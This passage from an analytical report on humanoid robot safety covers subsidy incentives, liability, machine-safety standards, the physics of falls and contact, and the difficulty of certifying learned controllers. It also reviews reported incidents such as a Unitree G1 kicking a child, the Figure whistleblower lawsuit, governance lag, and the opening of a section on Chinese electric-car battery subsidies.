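| Maker pays a quarter, subsidy requires a rate of 0.001 or less | 1,000 | $5,991 | 0.001 | 1 |

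A conditional subsidy also needs a way to measure safety, and counting accidents is not enough. A maker with 120 robots and a rate of 0.008 injuries per robot per year, eight times the limit, would have a 38% chance of a year without injuries. The government would need a test that predicts injuries, so it has a reason to pay for a good safety standard.

The result for flat subsidies assumes that makers pay for safety on each robot, as they do for a sensor. But design work and test programmes are one-off costs, and Tsoy finds that a larger market increases this kind of investment. Suppose $2 million of one-off spending reduces the injury rate as much as $2,000 per robot did before, and L is still 0.25. A maker with 1,000 robots spends $1.83 million and again has 8 injuries a year. With 3,000 robots, it spends $4.03 million and the rate falls to about 0.0027, so it still has 8 injuries. A maker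 with 120 robots, the Chinese average in 2025, spends nothing. A flat subsidy may therefore do less harm if it helps a few makers grow than if it keeps many small ones in business.

### Deadlines, cash reserves and buyers

A delivery deadline lowers s because testing takes time as well as money. If each dollar of testing also costs a dollar in late or lost payments, the maker will spend as little on safety as if L had halved. Some tests, such as running a robot for months to find out which parts wear out, may not fit before the deadline however much the maker spends. A deadline can also undo the benefits of cooperation. In Gan's scenario, labs that coordinate face a 6% risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 47% if they can postpone completion by at most 12 months. The November deadline in the June 2026 notice limited the time for the safety assessments under it.

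Low cash reserves have a similar effect, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In the worked example, a maker with $250,000 in cash would treat a $1 million injury as if L were 0.25, even if the law held it fully responsible. A price war that drains a maker's cash can therefore reduce its safety spending without any change in the law.

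Insurance helps if the insurer can observe a maker's precautions and charge less for better ones. Otherwise it can make the maker less careful. The Chinese provinces exploring robot insurance would therefore need reliable test results for insurers to use. Firms with little to lose also have little reason to buy insurance.

Shavell also finds that firms with limited assets take more care under a negligence rule, which frees them from liability if they took proper precautions. Suppose courts regard $4,605 of safety spending as proper care. A maker with L = 0.5, which would otherwise spend $3,219, now does better to spend the full $4,605 and avoid all liability. A maker with L = 0.25 still finds it cheaper to be negligent. If courts used a published safety standard to define proper care, even a recommended standard could raise spending among makers with enough to lose.

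Buyers who can see how safe a robot is raise s by paying less for a dangerous one. If the maker pays a quarter of the cost of an injury and the buyer expects to bear half, the maker loses the first share through its own payments and the second through a lower price. It therefore acts as if L were 0.75 and spends about $4,030. This effect is weaker for injuries to bystanders, which may cost the buyer nothing, and when the buyer cannot tell which robots are safer or has a government target to meet.

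### Predictions for other industries

The models and the example lead to several predictions that electric cars, solar panels and drones can test:

- Makers improve whatever a subsidy measures. If battery subsidies reward range, range should improve faster than fire safety until the criteria cover fire safety as well. Equal progress on both from the start would count against this.
- Price cuts first affect the qualities that buyers cannot check. As solar prices fall, slow or hidden faults should become more common than obvious ones. If they do not, then buyers, lenders or savings from larger production may have protected quality.
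- Products that makers rush to finish before a subsidy ends or a target falls due should fail more often than those finished well before.
- Large makers should invest more in one-off safety features than small ones. A dominant firm such as DJI should therefore add them earlier than its small competitors, even without a legal requirement.
- A binding minimum should improve the cheapest products most, and stronger firms may support it because it stops rivals from undercutting them. Voluntary restraint by one firm should have much less effect on the others.

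## Why a walking robot is hard to make safe and certify

Buyers, insurers and governments can reward safe robots only if they can tell them apart from dangerous ones. Engineers have an established way to do this for factory machines, but it relies heavily on the machine becoming harmless once it stops. A legged humanoid may fall over when it stops, and the main robot standards were written for machines that stay stable when stopped.

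### How engineers make machines safe

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, begins with a risk assessment. The maker lists the ways a machine could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. The maker then reduces the risks in a fixed order, starting with changes to the design, such as rounding an edge or fitting a weaker motor. Next come safeguards against the remaining hazards, such as fences or sensors that stop the machine. Warnings and instructions come last because they work only if people follow them.

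An automatic stop is a safety function, and the maker has to show that it is reliable enough. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, from performance level a, the least reliable, to e. Prather and Keller explain that the functions guarding against an industrial robot's most serious risks typically have to reach level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Makers often use two separate circuits so that a single fault does not disable the function.

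That limit is strict for one robot but less so for a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, they run for 20 million hours in total. A safety function that only just met level d would fail dangerously about 20 times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in danger at that moment.

### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

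Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has come to rest. Even a category 0 stop usually works for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes lock the joints when the power goes off and the arm stays where it is.

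A standing object stays upright without help only if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A walking robot's centre of mass regularly moves outside that area, and the robot relies on its next step to catch itself. If the power goes off in mid-step, the robot either goes limp and collapses or, if it has brakes, locks in position and topples. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable. A toppling robot takes longer to fall than an object in free fall, which drops 0.6 metres in 0.35 seconds, but someone beside it still has little time to move.

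Most safety standards also require that a stop create no new hazards, which a walking robot can hardly guarantee. It may have to take another step or swing an arm to regain its balance, and the person who pressed the emergency button may be standing within reach.

Prather and Keller give a sample scale for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- Level 0: the robot cuts power to everything.
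- Level 1: it applies brakes.
- Level 2: it curls up, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position.
- Level 4: it always moves in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

A robot at level 3 needs working sensors, computers and motors to respond to an emergency, so its response may fail if one of them caused the emergency. Backup power in the joints helps only when the main supply is lost. Level 4 avoids this weakness but restricts everything the robot does, including where it can stand while handing someone a box.

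### What the industrial standards leave out

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers its installation and use in a workplace. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and adds rules on cybersecurity. A factory can protect people with scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) explains.

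Part 1 of ISO (2025) excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is part of a mobile platform. A maker could therefore apply the standard to a humanoid's arms but not to its walking or falling. Part 1 also excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public. If a factory humanoid moved to a shop to greet customers, the standard would no longer cover even its arms.

Prather and Keller found only one safety standard whose scope does not exclude robots that balance actively, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. Its stability tests cover loads that are too heavy or too far from the base, which make a wheeled robot tip over. They do not cover whether a robot can recover from a bad step.

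ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and ISO has since moved its requirements into ISO 10218. The specification offers two main ways to protect people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone gets too close. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the contact must stay within limits based on the onset of pain.

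According to Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, the contact limits cover 29 places on the body, each with a limit on force and a limit on pressure. DGUV (2019), the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that pressure is the constraint when the contact area is small, so the permitted force rises with the area. Beyond a certain area the force limit applies, and spreading the contact further does not allow more force. Padding therefore helps a robot with narrow metal fingers, but it cannot make a force above that limit acceptable.

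Prather and Keller identify two problems with applying these limits to humanoids. The limits assume a single arm on a stable base, and nobody knows how they should change for a whole body that can fall. They are also meant for people deliberately working with a robot, so accidental contact with a passer-by needs its own risk assessment.

### The energy of a fall

A fall releases energy equal to the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the distance its centre of mass drops. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 206 joules. The average humanoid in 2025 weighed 66 kg and would release about 388 joules over the same distance.

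ISO/TS 15066 treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. It allows a force of 140 newtons for sustained pressure and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The energy stored in a spring is the force squared divided by twice the stiffness, so the impact limit corresponds to 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules.

The whole robot's fall releases 206 joules, about 130 times the 1.6-joule limit for energy going into one part of a person's chest, but much of the fall's energy would go into the floor and the robot's own frame. Still, if just 0.8% of it went into the chest, it would exceed the limit. Because the limit is based on pain, exceeding it does not necessarily mean a serious injury. A robot that lands on a small child or traps someone underneath it can also cause harm that a brief impact to an adult's chest does not represent.

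Walking into someone can exceed the limit too. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg. If a rigid 66 kg robot walks into it at speed v, the energy available to compress the chest is:

½ × (40 × 66) / (40 + 66) × v²

At 0.5 metres per second, the suggested maximum for humanoids near people in China's voluntary standard, the robot would transfer about 3.1 joules, or twice the limit. It would have to slow to about 0.35 metres per second to meet the limit. A real robot would probably transfer less energy because its joints give and only part of its mass is behind the point of contact. But the result suggests that a speed limit alone is not enough, because the robot's weight and padding also matter.

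### Homes and public places

The current edition of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots used outside industry, in particular mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. It calls for makers to minimise the risk of overturning or falling but, as Prather and Keller point out, it refers to wheelchair tests for the details. A wheelchair test shows whether a device tips on a slope, so it is a poor guide to whether a robot that can step sideways to regain its balance will fall.

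A revision nearing final approval in mid-2026 would extend the standard to service robots for personal and commercial use. ISO says it includes conditions for physical contact and more information on the reliability of safety functions. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with Jae-Seong Lee of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, says in its introduction that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement.

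Lee's own criticism is narrower and mainly concerns hazards that arise because people and robots react to each other. A robot that moves aside may cause an older person to change direction, which changes what the robot does next. Lee argues that ISO 13482 recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but has no binding criteria or tests for those that come from this interaction. Makers cannot avoid the problem by restricting a home robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults, because children, pets, visitors and clutter are normal in a home. He also argues that older people, often the main intended users, have too little say in the groups that write the standard.

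A separate ISO document describes test methods for some of the other hazards in ISO 13482, but it lets manufacturers choose the tests and settings based on their own risk assessments. Two manufacturers could therefore test similar robots quite differently, and a buyer could not easily compare the results. The lack of enforcement is a weaker objection, because ISO standards generally rely on laws and contracts to enforce them.

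### Why learned behaviour is hard to certify

Performance levels work well for electronic parts, because engineers can combine the known failure rates of a sensor, a processor and a switch. But a robot can lose its balance when every part is working, for example because the floor is wetter than its controller allowed for. Prather and Keller compare this with self-driving cars, whose makers use another standard, ISO 21448, to look for situations in which a system works as designed but is still not good enough. They suggest a similar analysis for humanoids.

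Direct tests of balance would help, but in 2025 Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids. They propose pushing a robot while it stands, making it walk over uneven ground, loading it with different weights and knocking it over to measure the impact. But there are far too many combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance to test them all, and nobody has shown how well laboratory results predict falls at work.

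Learned controllers make this harder. Engineers write the rules of a conventional controller and can examine them. A learned controller is a neural network that has acquired its behaviour from data or simulated practice, and engineers cannot tell from its numerical settings what it will do on an unfamiliar floor. Sharif (2026) argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* that existing safety practice often assumes pre-programmed movements with a worst case that engineers can define in advance. As a founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, he has a commercial interest in new methods, but Prather and Keller also find that learned controllers make the risk harder to understand.

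A robot's cameras and joint sensors almost never produce exactly the same input twice, so a test does not show for certain what the robot will do later. This is probably a bigger difficulty than randomness, on which Sharif puts much of the blame. A network with fixed settings can give the same output every time it receives the same input.

Software updates also make certification harder, because a laboratory can only test the version it receives. An update that adds towel folding may also change how the robot shifts its weight. On Prather and Keller's sample scale for learning, robots at the top levels continue to learn while they work, so they have no fixed version to certify.

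A maker relying on experience alone would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million hours. In general, N hours without a dangerous failure show, with the same confidence, a rate below about 3/N per hour. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, had logged more than 65,000 hours with customers by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if those hours included no dangerous failures, they would only show a rate below about one in 22,000 hours.

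| Robots, each working 8 hours a day | Time to reach 3 million hours |
|---|---|
| 120 (the average Chinese maker's shipments in 2025) | 8.6 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 year |
| 10,000 | 38 days |

Large fleets therefore produce evidence quickly, and a deployment target could improve safety in this way. But the people around the robots bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If each update restarted the count, a maker with 10,000 robots that updated them every month would never reach 3 million hours on one version. In practice, makers also use simulation, laboratory tests and analysis of each change, so they do not have to start from zero. They must still judge how much of the old evidence applies after an update, and a maker under pressure to release the update has a reason to be generous.

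A maker can limit retesting by keeping the certified safety functions separate from the learned software. It can then update how the robot folds towels, for example, without changing the functions that stop the robot. This works fairly well for a robot on a stable wheeled base, which a simple controller can stop by cutting the power. It is harder for a legged robot, which has to stay balanced to stop safely. If the balance controller is a learned network, it becomes part of the safety function, and the maker cannot update it without reopening the certification.

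Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions. The company wants the specification to cover measured performance, including how often and why a model fails, and monitoring after deployment to detect any decline. Monitoring can catch problems that testing missed, but only if the maker collects reliable data and is willing to withdraw a bad update.

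Updates also need to be secure, because an attacker who can alter the software can alter the robot's behaviour. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer considered cybersecurity or standards.

### What makers do about it now

The simplest way to reduce the risk of falling is to replace the legs with a wide wheeled base. Machine safety practice generally prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it, and a wheeled base removes most of this one. The robot can still run into people or tip over with a heavy load, but cutting the power normally leaves it standing. However, it cannot climb stairs or step over obstacles, which is much of the reason for giving a robot legs. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags and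 overhead supports, but give no results for how much these reduce injuries.

For robots that keep their legs, physical barriers are the best-established protection. Agility's earlier Digit robots worked behind them at every customer site. Barriers don't rely on the robot to recognise a person or keep its balance. However, they have to withstand a fall, and workers still have to enter for maintenance. They also take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20" enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

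Agility's experience also shows how a safety device can create a hazard. The company first relied on a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell. Agility then put a safety controller on board, separate from the main computer, to intervene if there is an error in the main software. This controller supports functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes the addition of a category 1 stop, which keeps the robot's motors powered until it can stop without falling. Agility still didn't consider these measures enough to let people work beside the robot without a barrier.

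In September 2026 the company introduced Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and an onboard Nvidia computer processes the data. Depending on where a person is, the robot moves away, stops or sits down, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

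Sitting or kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so it releases less energy if the power then fails. The video shows that Digit 5 can do this, but not how often it misses a person or fails to finish the movement. The safety controller's performance level does not measure this either, because the controller may carry out every stop command correctly and still do nothing if the vision system never recognises the person. If 10,000 robots each met 200 people a day and missed one in 10,000, they would miss 200 people a day. Few of those encounters would end in injury, but the evidence still needs to include a miss rate.

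The robot also has to detect people early enough to sit down before they come within reach of a fall. Suppose sitting down takes two seconds and someone approaches at a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second, covering 3.2 metres in that time. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, because that is roughly how far it can fall. An average humanoid is 1.6 metres tall, so it would have to detect the person 4.8 metres away. A robot three metres from a blind corner cannot do this, however good its cameras are, so the factory has to change the layout or keep the robot away from the corner.

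Caution also reduces the robot's working time. If people pass 30 times an hour and each pass interrupts the robot for 20 seconds, it loses ten minutes of every hour. A customer who pays for output may ask for a smaller zone or a less sensitive detector, and a maker competing for the order may agree. A published minimum distance would make it easier for the maker to refuse.

Agility also has a commercial reason to improve safety, because robots that can leave their enclosures can do more jobs. The company says it learned what industrial safety involves from the strict requirements of early customers, including Amazon in 2023, and it is now helping to write ISO 25785-1. It could afford this work because investors were willing to cover large losses. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $140 million on revenue of about $1.8 million.

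## What humanoids already in use show about safety practice

Most humanoids at work today are in research labs, training centres and factory trials, where few members of the public come near them. Shows are an important exception, and the best-documented injury happened at one in June 2026, when a robot performing martial arts kicked a child. Injury reports can reveal weak safety practice at particular sites, but there are too few to estimate an injury rate.

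### Where the robots work and who controls them

According to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, the about 12,800 humanoids that China made in 2025 went mainly to training centres, research labs, logistics firms and factories. Most factory use consists of small trials at a single workstation. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, is testing its Walker robots in electric car plants, where they inspect parts, sort materials and do simple assembly. Its founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

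Even simple jobs can require delicate control of force. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment factories where robots have to separate pieces of fabric. The robots distort the cloth if they use too much force and cannot grip it if they use too little.

Other jobs bring robots closer to the public. Chan's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026) mentions humanoids that direct traffic and make coffee, and orders for robots to sort parcels at postal centres. Makers also want to sell humanoids as household helpers, according to CBS News' *Inside China's relentless race to develop humanoid robot helpers*. But IANS's *China's humanoid robots impressive on stage, unproven in factories* (2026) reported in October that impressive demonstrations were still not leading to commercially sustainable mass deployment.

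MERICS finds that humanoids in demonstrations mostly follow a script or are controlled remotely. Chen, Baptista and Park (2026) report in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* that Tang Wenbin, who heads a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working". In April 2026 Reuters visited a training centre in the southern city of Liuzhou, where a dozen people in headsets guided robots through tasks such as packing noodles. Chen and colleagues also report that a novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one 50.

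The Liuzhou centre has more than 100 humanoids. If each trainer guides one at a time, at most about 12% can be moving at once. Anyone who judges by the number of robots at a site can therefore greatly overestimate how much experience the robots are gaining.

Who controls the robot during that time also matters. A robot following a script may not react when a child steps forward. A remote operator watches through the robot's cameras and can stop it. Only autonomous work tests whether the robot itself notices people, so a year of safe remote operation is weak evidence of how the robot would behave on its own.

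Operators also differ in how far they keep people from their robots. Agility long kept its Digit robots behind barriers, but at the June show evidently nothing stopped a small child from coming within reach of a kicking robot.

### The kick in Xinjiang and other incidents

The June accident happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, when a Unitree G1 performing a spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy was of kindergarten age and had leaned in close to the robot. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a video in which he doubles over and collapses while the robot backs away. He was not seriously injured.

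The robot was probably carrying out its programmed routine with the boy in the way, although someone posted the video on Reddit under the title "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". According to a subheading in Prada's article, unnamed engineers thought the robot was working "as intended". If they were right, more reliable parts would not have prevented the injury. The robot needed a way to detect the boy and interrupt the kick, or the park needed to keep him further away.

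The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so an inexpensive rope barrier two metres from the robot would have kept spectators beyond the reach of a kick or a fall, provided that the robot stayed in place.

The force of the kick is unknown. Lim gives 100 newtons for the G1, but this may be a confusion with the torque of its joints, which Prada puts at over 100 newton-metres. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, allows a brief force of up to 220 newtons on the abdomen. This limit is meant for adult workers, not children, and a 100-newton kick would be within it. The specification gives the abdomen a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, so the limit corresponds to an energy of 220² / (2 × 10,000), or about 2.4 joules. If the robot's lower leg acted like a 2 kg mass moving at 3 metres per second, it would carry 9 joules, nearly four times as much.

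Neither Prada nor Lim reports that Unitree or the park changed anything after the accident. A minimum distance for spectators or a warning to owners would have been some evidence that they had learned from it.

Lim mentions two earlier incidents, but only briefly and secondhand. In one, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi province in March swung its arm and injured a child. In the other, which Lim places at the first "Robot Olympics" in May, a competing robot left its track and hit a spectator. Beijing held its first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, so he may mean another event, or the date may be wrong.

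Some popular videos show no injury. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Engineers could learn from such a failure, especially about protecting the battery and wiring in a fall, but it should not be counted as an injury.

| Date | Robot and setting | Reported harm | Evidence |
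|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Unitree G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi | Arm struck and injured a child | Second-hand report by Lim |
| June 2026 | Unitree G1 at an amusement park in Xinjiang | Kick to a child's stomach, no serious injury | Video, with reports by Prada and Lim |
| August 2026 | Robot training for a competition | Damage to the robot | Video described by Landymore |
| Uncertain | Robot at a competition | Collision with a spectator | Second-hand report by Lim |

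### Security tests

A robot can also become dangerous if someone else takes control of it. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The test was presented at IROS, a robotics conference, in October 2026. It shows that a security flaw can lead to physical injury, but not how often such attacks happen or how many robots have the same weakness.

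In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that could give an attacker full control. They said they had first contacted the company in May and that it had stopped replying in July. Unitree announced at the end of September, less than two weeks after publication, that it had completed most of the fixes. The company may have been working on them for months, but the timing suggests that publicity was more effective than private warnings. The fixes protect only the robots that receive them, and many owners of cheap robots may not install updates.

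Makers can limit the damage from such flaws with a separate safety controller that remote commands cannot change. A simple limit on force or speed would still apply if an attacker took over the main computer.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed allegations about safety practice inside a humanoid company come from the United States. On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in federal court in northern California. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he also accuses the company of dismissing several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly.

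According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer in September that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists further allegations from the complaint, including that the robots had no reliable way to sense people nearby and that Figure had not completed safety certifications.

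The allegation about sensing may matter more than the one about force. Factories can keep people away from a dangerously strong robot, but Figure wants to put its robots in homes, where a fence is impractical. If a strong robot in a home can't reliably detect people, the residents lose one of their main protections.

Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case, according to The Rundown Robotics. By early December 2026 there was apparently no ruling on the merits. A ruling might not settle whether the robots were safe, because the central legal question is why Figure dismissed him. But the case could bring test results and internal messages into the public record.

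The allegations fit what models of competition predict. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that two months before the lawsuit, investors had valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. Gruendel says that executives asked him for a safety plan to show investors and later weakened it. If so, investors cared enough about safety to ask for a plan, but could not easily check whether the company followed it.

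### Missing hours and unreported injuries

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation near people, and both are missing for humanoids. Suppose the accidents in Shanxi and Xinjiang were the only two injuries at robot shows in the first half of 2026. If 5,000 robots each performed for two hours a week over those 26 weeks, they worked 260,000 hours, or 130,000 hours per injury. If only 500 robots performed, the figure is 13,000 hours per injury. If instead those two accidents were only a tenth of the injuries that occurred, the figures fall to 13,000 and 1,300. Reasonable guesses therefore give rates that differ by a factor of 100.

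The number of accidents could rise even if each robot became safer, because China made more than three times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. A low accident rate per hour would also be weak evidence of safety if most of the hours came from fenced workstations or training centres. Hours at public shows therefore need to be counted separately from hours behind a barrier.

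Videos are also a biased sample, because a robot in a clown wig attracts more attention than one that bruises a worker's hand.

Accidents with conventional robots are better documented in official records, at least in workplaces. US employers must report any injury that puts a worker in hospital to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. The Machine Record, a private register of machine accidents, includes a case based on one such report, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. In February 2019 a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. An interlock normally prevents a machine from running while the door is open, but the report suggests that a worker can lose this protection by closing the door from inside.

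The OSHA rule would apply if a humanoid put an American warehouse worker in hospital, but not if it did the same to a child at a show. OSHA reports also do not include the hours that similar robots worked without an accident. In China, the June 2026 deployment notice does not require firms to report accidents to the ministries that issued it.

Makers probably have much of the missing information already, because robots can record their own operating time, software version and falls. China's identity system for humanoids could make it easier to combine these records. *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots* (Trock, 2026) describes the system as a way to keep track of the tens of thousands of robots in operation. But an identity number does not show who was near a robot or what it did to them, so operators would also have to report injuries, near misses, how far they keep people from the robots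 and whether the robot was working autonomously.

### Does governance lag behind deployment?

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) defines governance lag as the delay between a measurable change in how firms use robots and an adequate response by public institutions. Liu divides it into three parts. Observational lag is the time before deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions affected.

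Liu is mostly concerned with jobs and wages, but his first two measures also work for injuries. He counts a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. He also points out that speed is not enough, because a regulator could respond quickly to the deployments it sees while most go unreported.

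By this test, the evidence for an observational lag in humanoid safety is strong. The Xinjiang kick became public within days, but only because someone filmed it. The evidence for an institutional lag is weaker. Six months after the kick, China had a draft guideline and six recommended standards due to take effect in April 2027, none of which creates an enforceable obligation for makers in general. However, local officials may have inspected the park or ordered changes without announcing it, and existing laws on product defects and workplace safety already apply to humanoids.

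The other half of the claim, that deployment is fast, is harder to support. Liu concedes that there is little data on robots using general AI models, and relies on figures for conventional industrial robots, which already have mature safety standards. China installed 295,045 of these in 2024. Chen and colleagues, IANS and MERICS all describe humanoids being produced faster than they are put to useful work. Robots that stand idle in a training centre add to the production figures but create little risk. Regulators may therefore have more time than those figures suggest, except for shows, where robots are already close to the public.

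Liu connects his argument to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known and hardest once they are clear. Accident reporting eases the dilemma because it reveals some effects earlier, and regulators can require it before they know what limits on force or distance to set.

### Does capability outpace safety research?

MERICS makes the related claim that the development of embodied AI's capabilities is "vastly outpacing safety research". It measures neither, and its description of clumsy robots in limited trials seems to be evidence against the claim. The claim makes more sense if movement and perception are considered separately. The G1 can perform a spinning kick, which requires excellent balance and powerful joints, but Lim reports that such robots still cannot recognise and avoid sudden changes around them. A slower robot with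 the same poor perception would have been less dangerous to the boy.

Reviews of the research give the claim partial support. Sárosi found a delay between technical advances and changes to the main safety standards. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review more than 500 papers, many of them from work on ordinary vision and language models, and conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to safety problems specific to embodied AI. These reviews do not compare how fast safety research and capabilities are growing, so they cannot show that the gap between them is widening.

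Chinese researchers are also working on the problem. Li is at Fudan University in Shanghai, and MERICS mentions a plan for making embodied AI safer that researchers in Shanghai and Beijing put forward in September 2025. The more immediate problem may be that operators do not take precautions that are already known, such as putting a rope around the robot in Xinjiang.

### American and Chinese firms

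All three reports of robots hitting people at public events come from China, while the most serious allegations about a company's internal decisions come from the United States. This doesn't show that either country's firms are more careful. MERICS estimates that China made about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025. If China also had 90% of the humanoids in use, and every robot had the same accident rate, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that three randomly chosen accidents all happened there. Internal disputes are also easier to learn about in the United States, because court complaints there become public when filed.

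The link between Chinese state support and these accidents is indirect. The accidents happened at amusement parks and festivals, not in factories with deployment quotas, and nothing in the reports shows that a government programme paid for the robots. Public support may still have contributed by helping makers and their suppliers expand and lower their prices. Lower prices make robots available to organisers who have no safety engineer and no experience with machinery.

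Chinese makers of factory robots also face strong pressure to cut costs. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites a Guotai Securities estimate that the price must fall to 160,000 yuan, a cut of 47% to 68%, to be commercially viable. That target equals two years of a worker's wages at 80,000 yuan a year. A robot that does only half as much work as a person in the same hours would save 80,000 yuan over two years, half the target price. Makers can achieve some of the cuts by producing more robots, but other cuts may come at the expense of safety.

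Private funding does not remove such pressure. Figure and Agility both depended on private investors, but Figure's alleged conduct is very different from Agility's long use of barriers. Agility's early customers had strict safety requirements, while Figure was aiming for a home market with no comparable industrial buyers. The customer may therefore affect safety more than the source of funding does. In China, a state-owned factory that requires a demanding test could likewise get a safer robot than a private park that rents the cheapest one.

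Some American makers may also be short of cash. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* reports that Michael LeBlanc, a co-founder of the humanoid company Foundation Future Industries, alleges it fired him after he raised concerns about missed payroll. His lawsuit is about money rather than safety, and no court has yet tested its claims. But a company that cannot pay its staff probably cannot pay for a long test programme or compensate someone its robot injures.

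## Electric cars: how subsidy criteria steered battery design

China's electric car subsidies are a test of the prediction that makers improve whatever determines their subsidy. From 2017, the government paid more for cars whose batteries stored more energy per kilogram. Many makers moved from a heavy but stable type of battery to a lighter one that catches fire more easily. There is fairly strong evidence that the subsidy influenced this choice, but much weaker evidence that it caused additional fires.

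### The density rule, year by year

China began subsidising electric vehicles in pilot cities in 2009 and extended the subsidies to private buyers in 2010, according to ICCT's *Adjustment to Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles in China* (2017). At first the payment for a battery-electric car did not depend on the battery's weight. Under the Chinese government's *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015), a car with a range of 100 km qualified for 25,000 yuan and one with a range of 250 km or more qualified for 55,000.

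In December 2016, China's finance ministry and three other central agencies added an energy density requirement to the subsidy criteria, measured in watt-hours per kilogram for the whole battery system. Their technical annex for 2017 set a minimum and paid a 10% bonus to cars well above it. The 2018 and 2019 annexes raised the minimum and divided cars into more bands. The 2020 annex kept the 2019 bands but lowered the payments.

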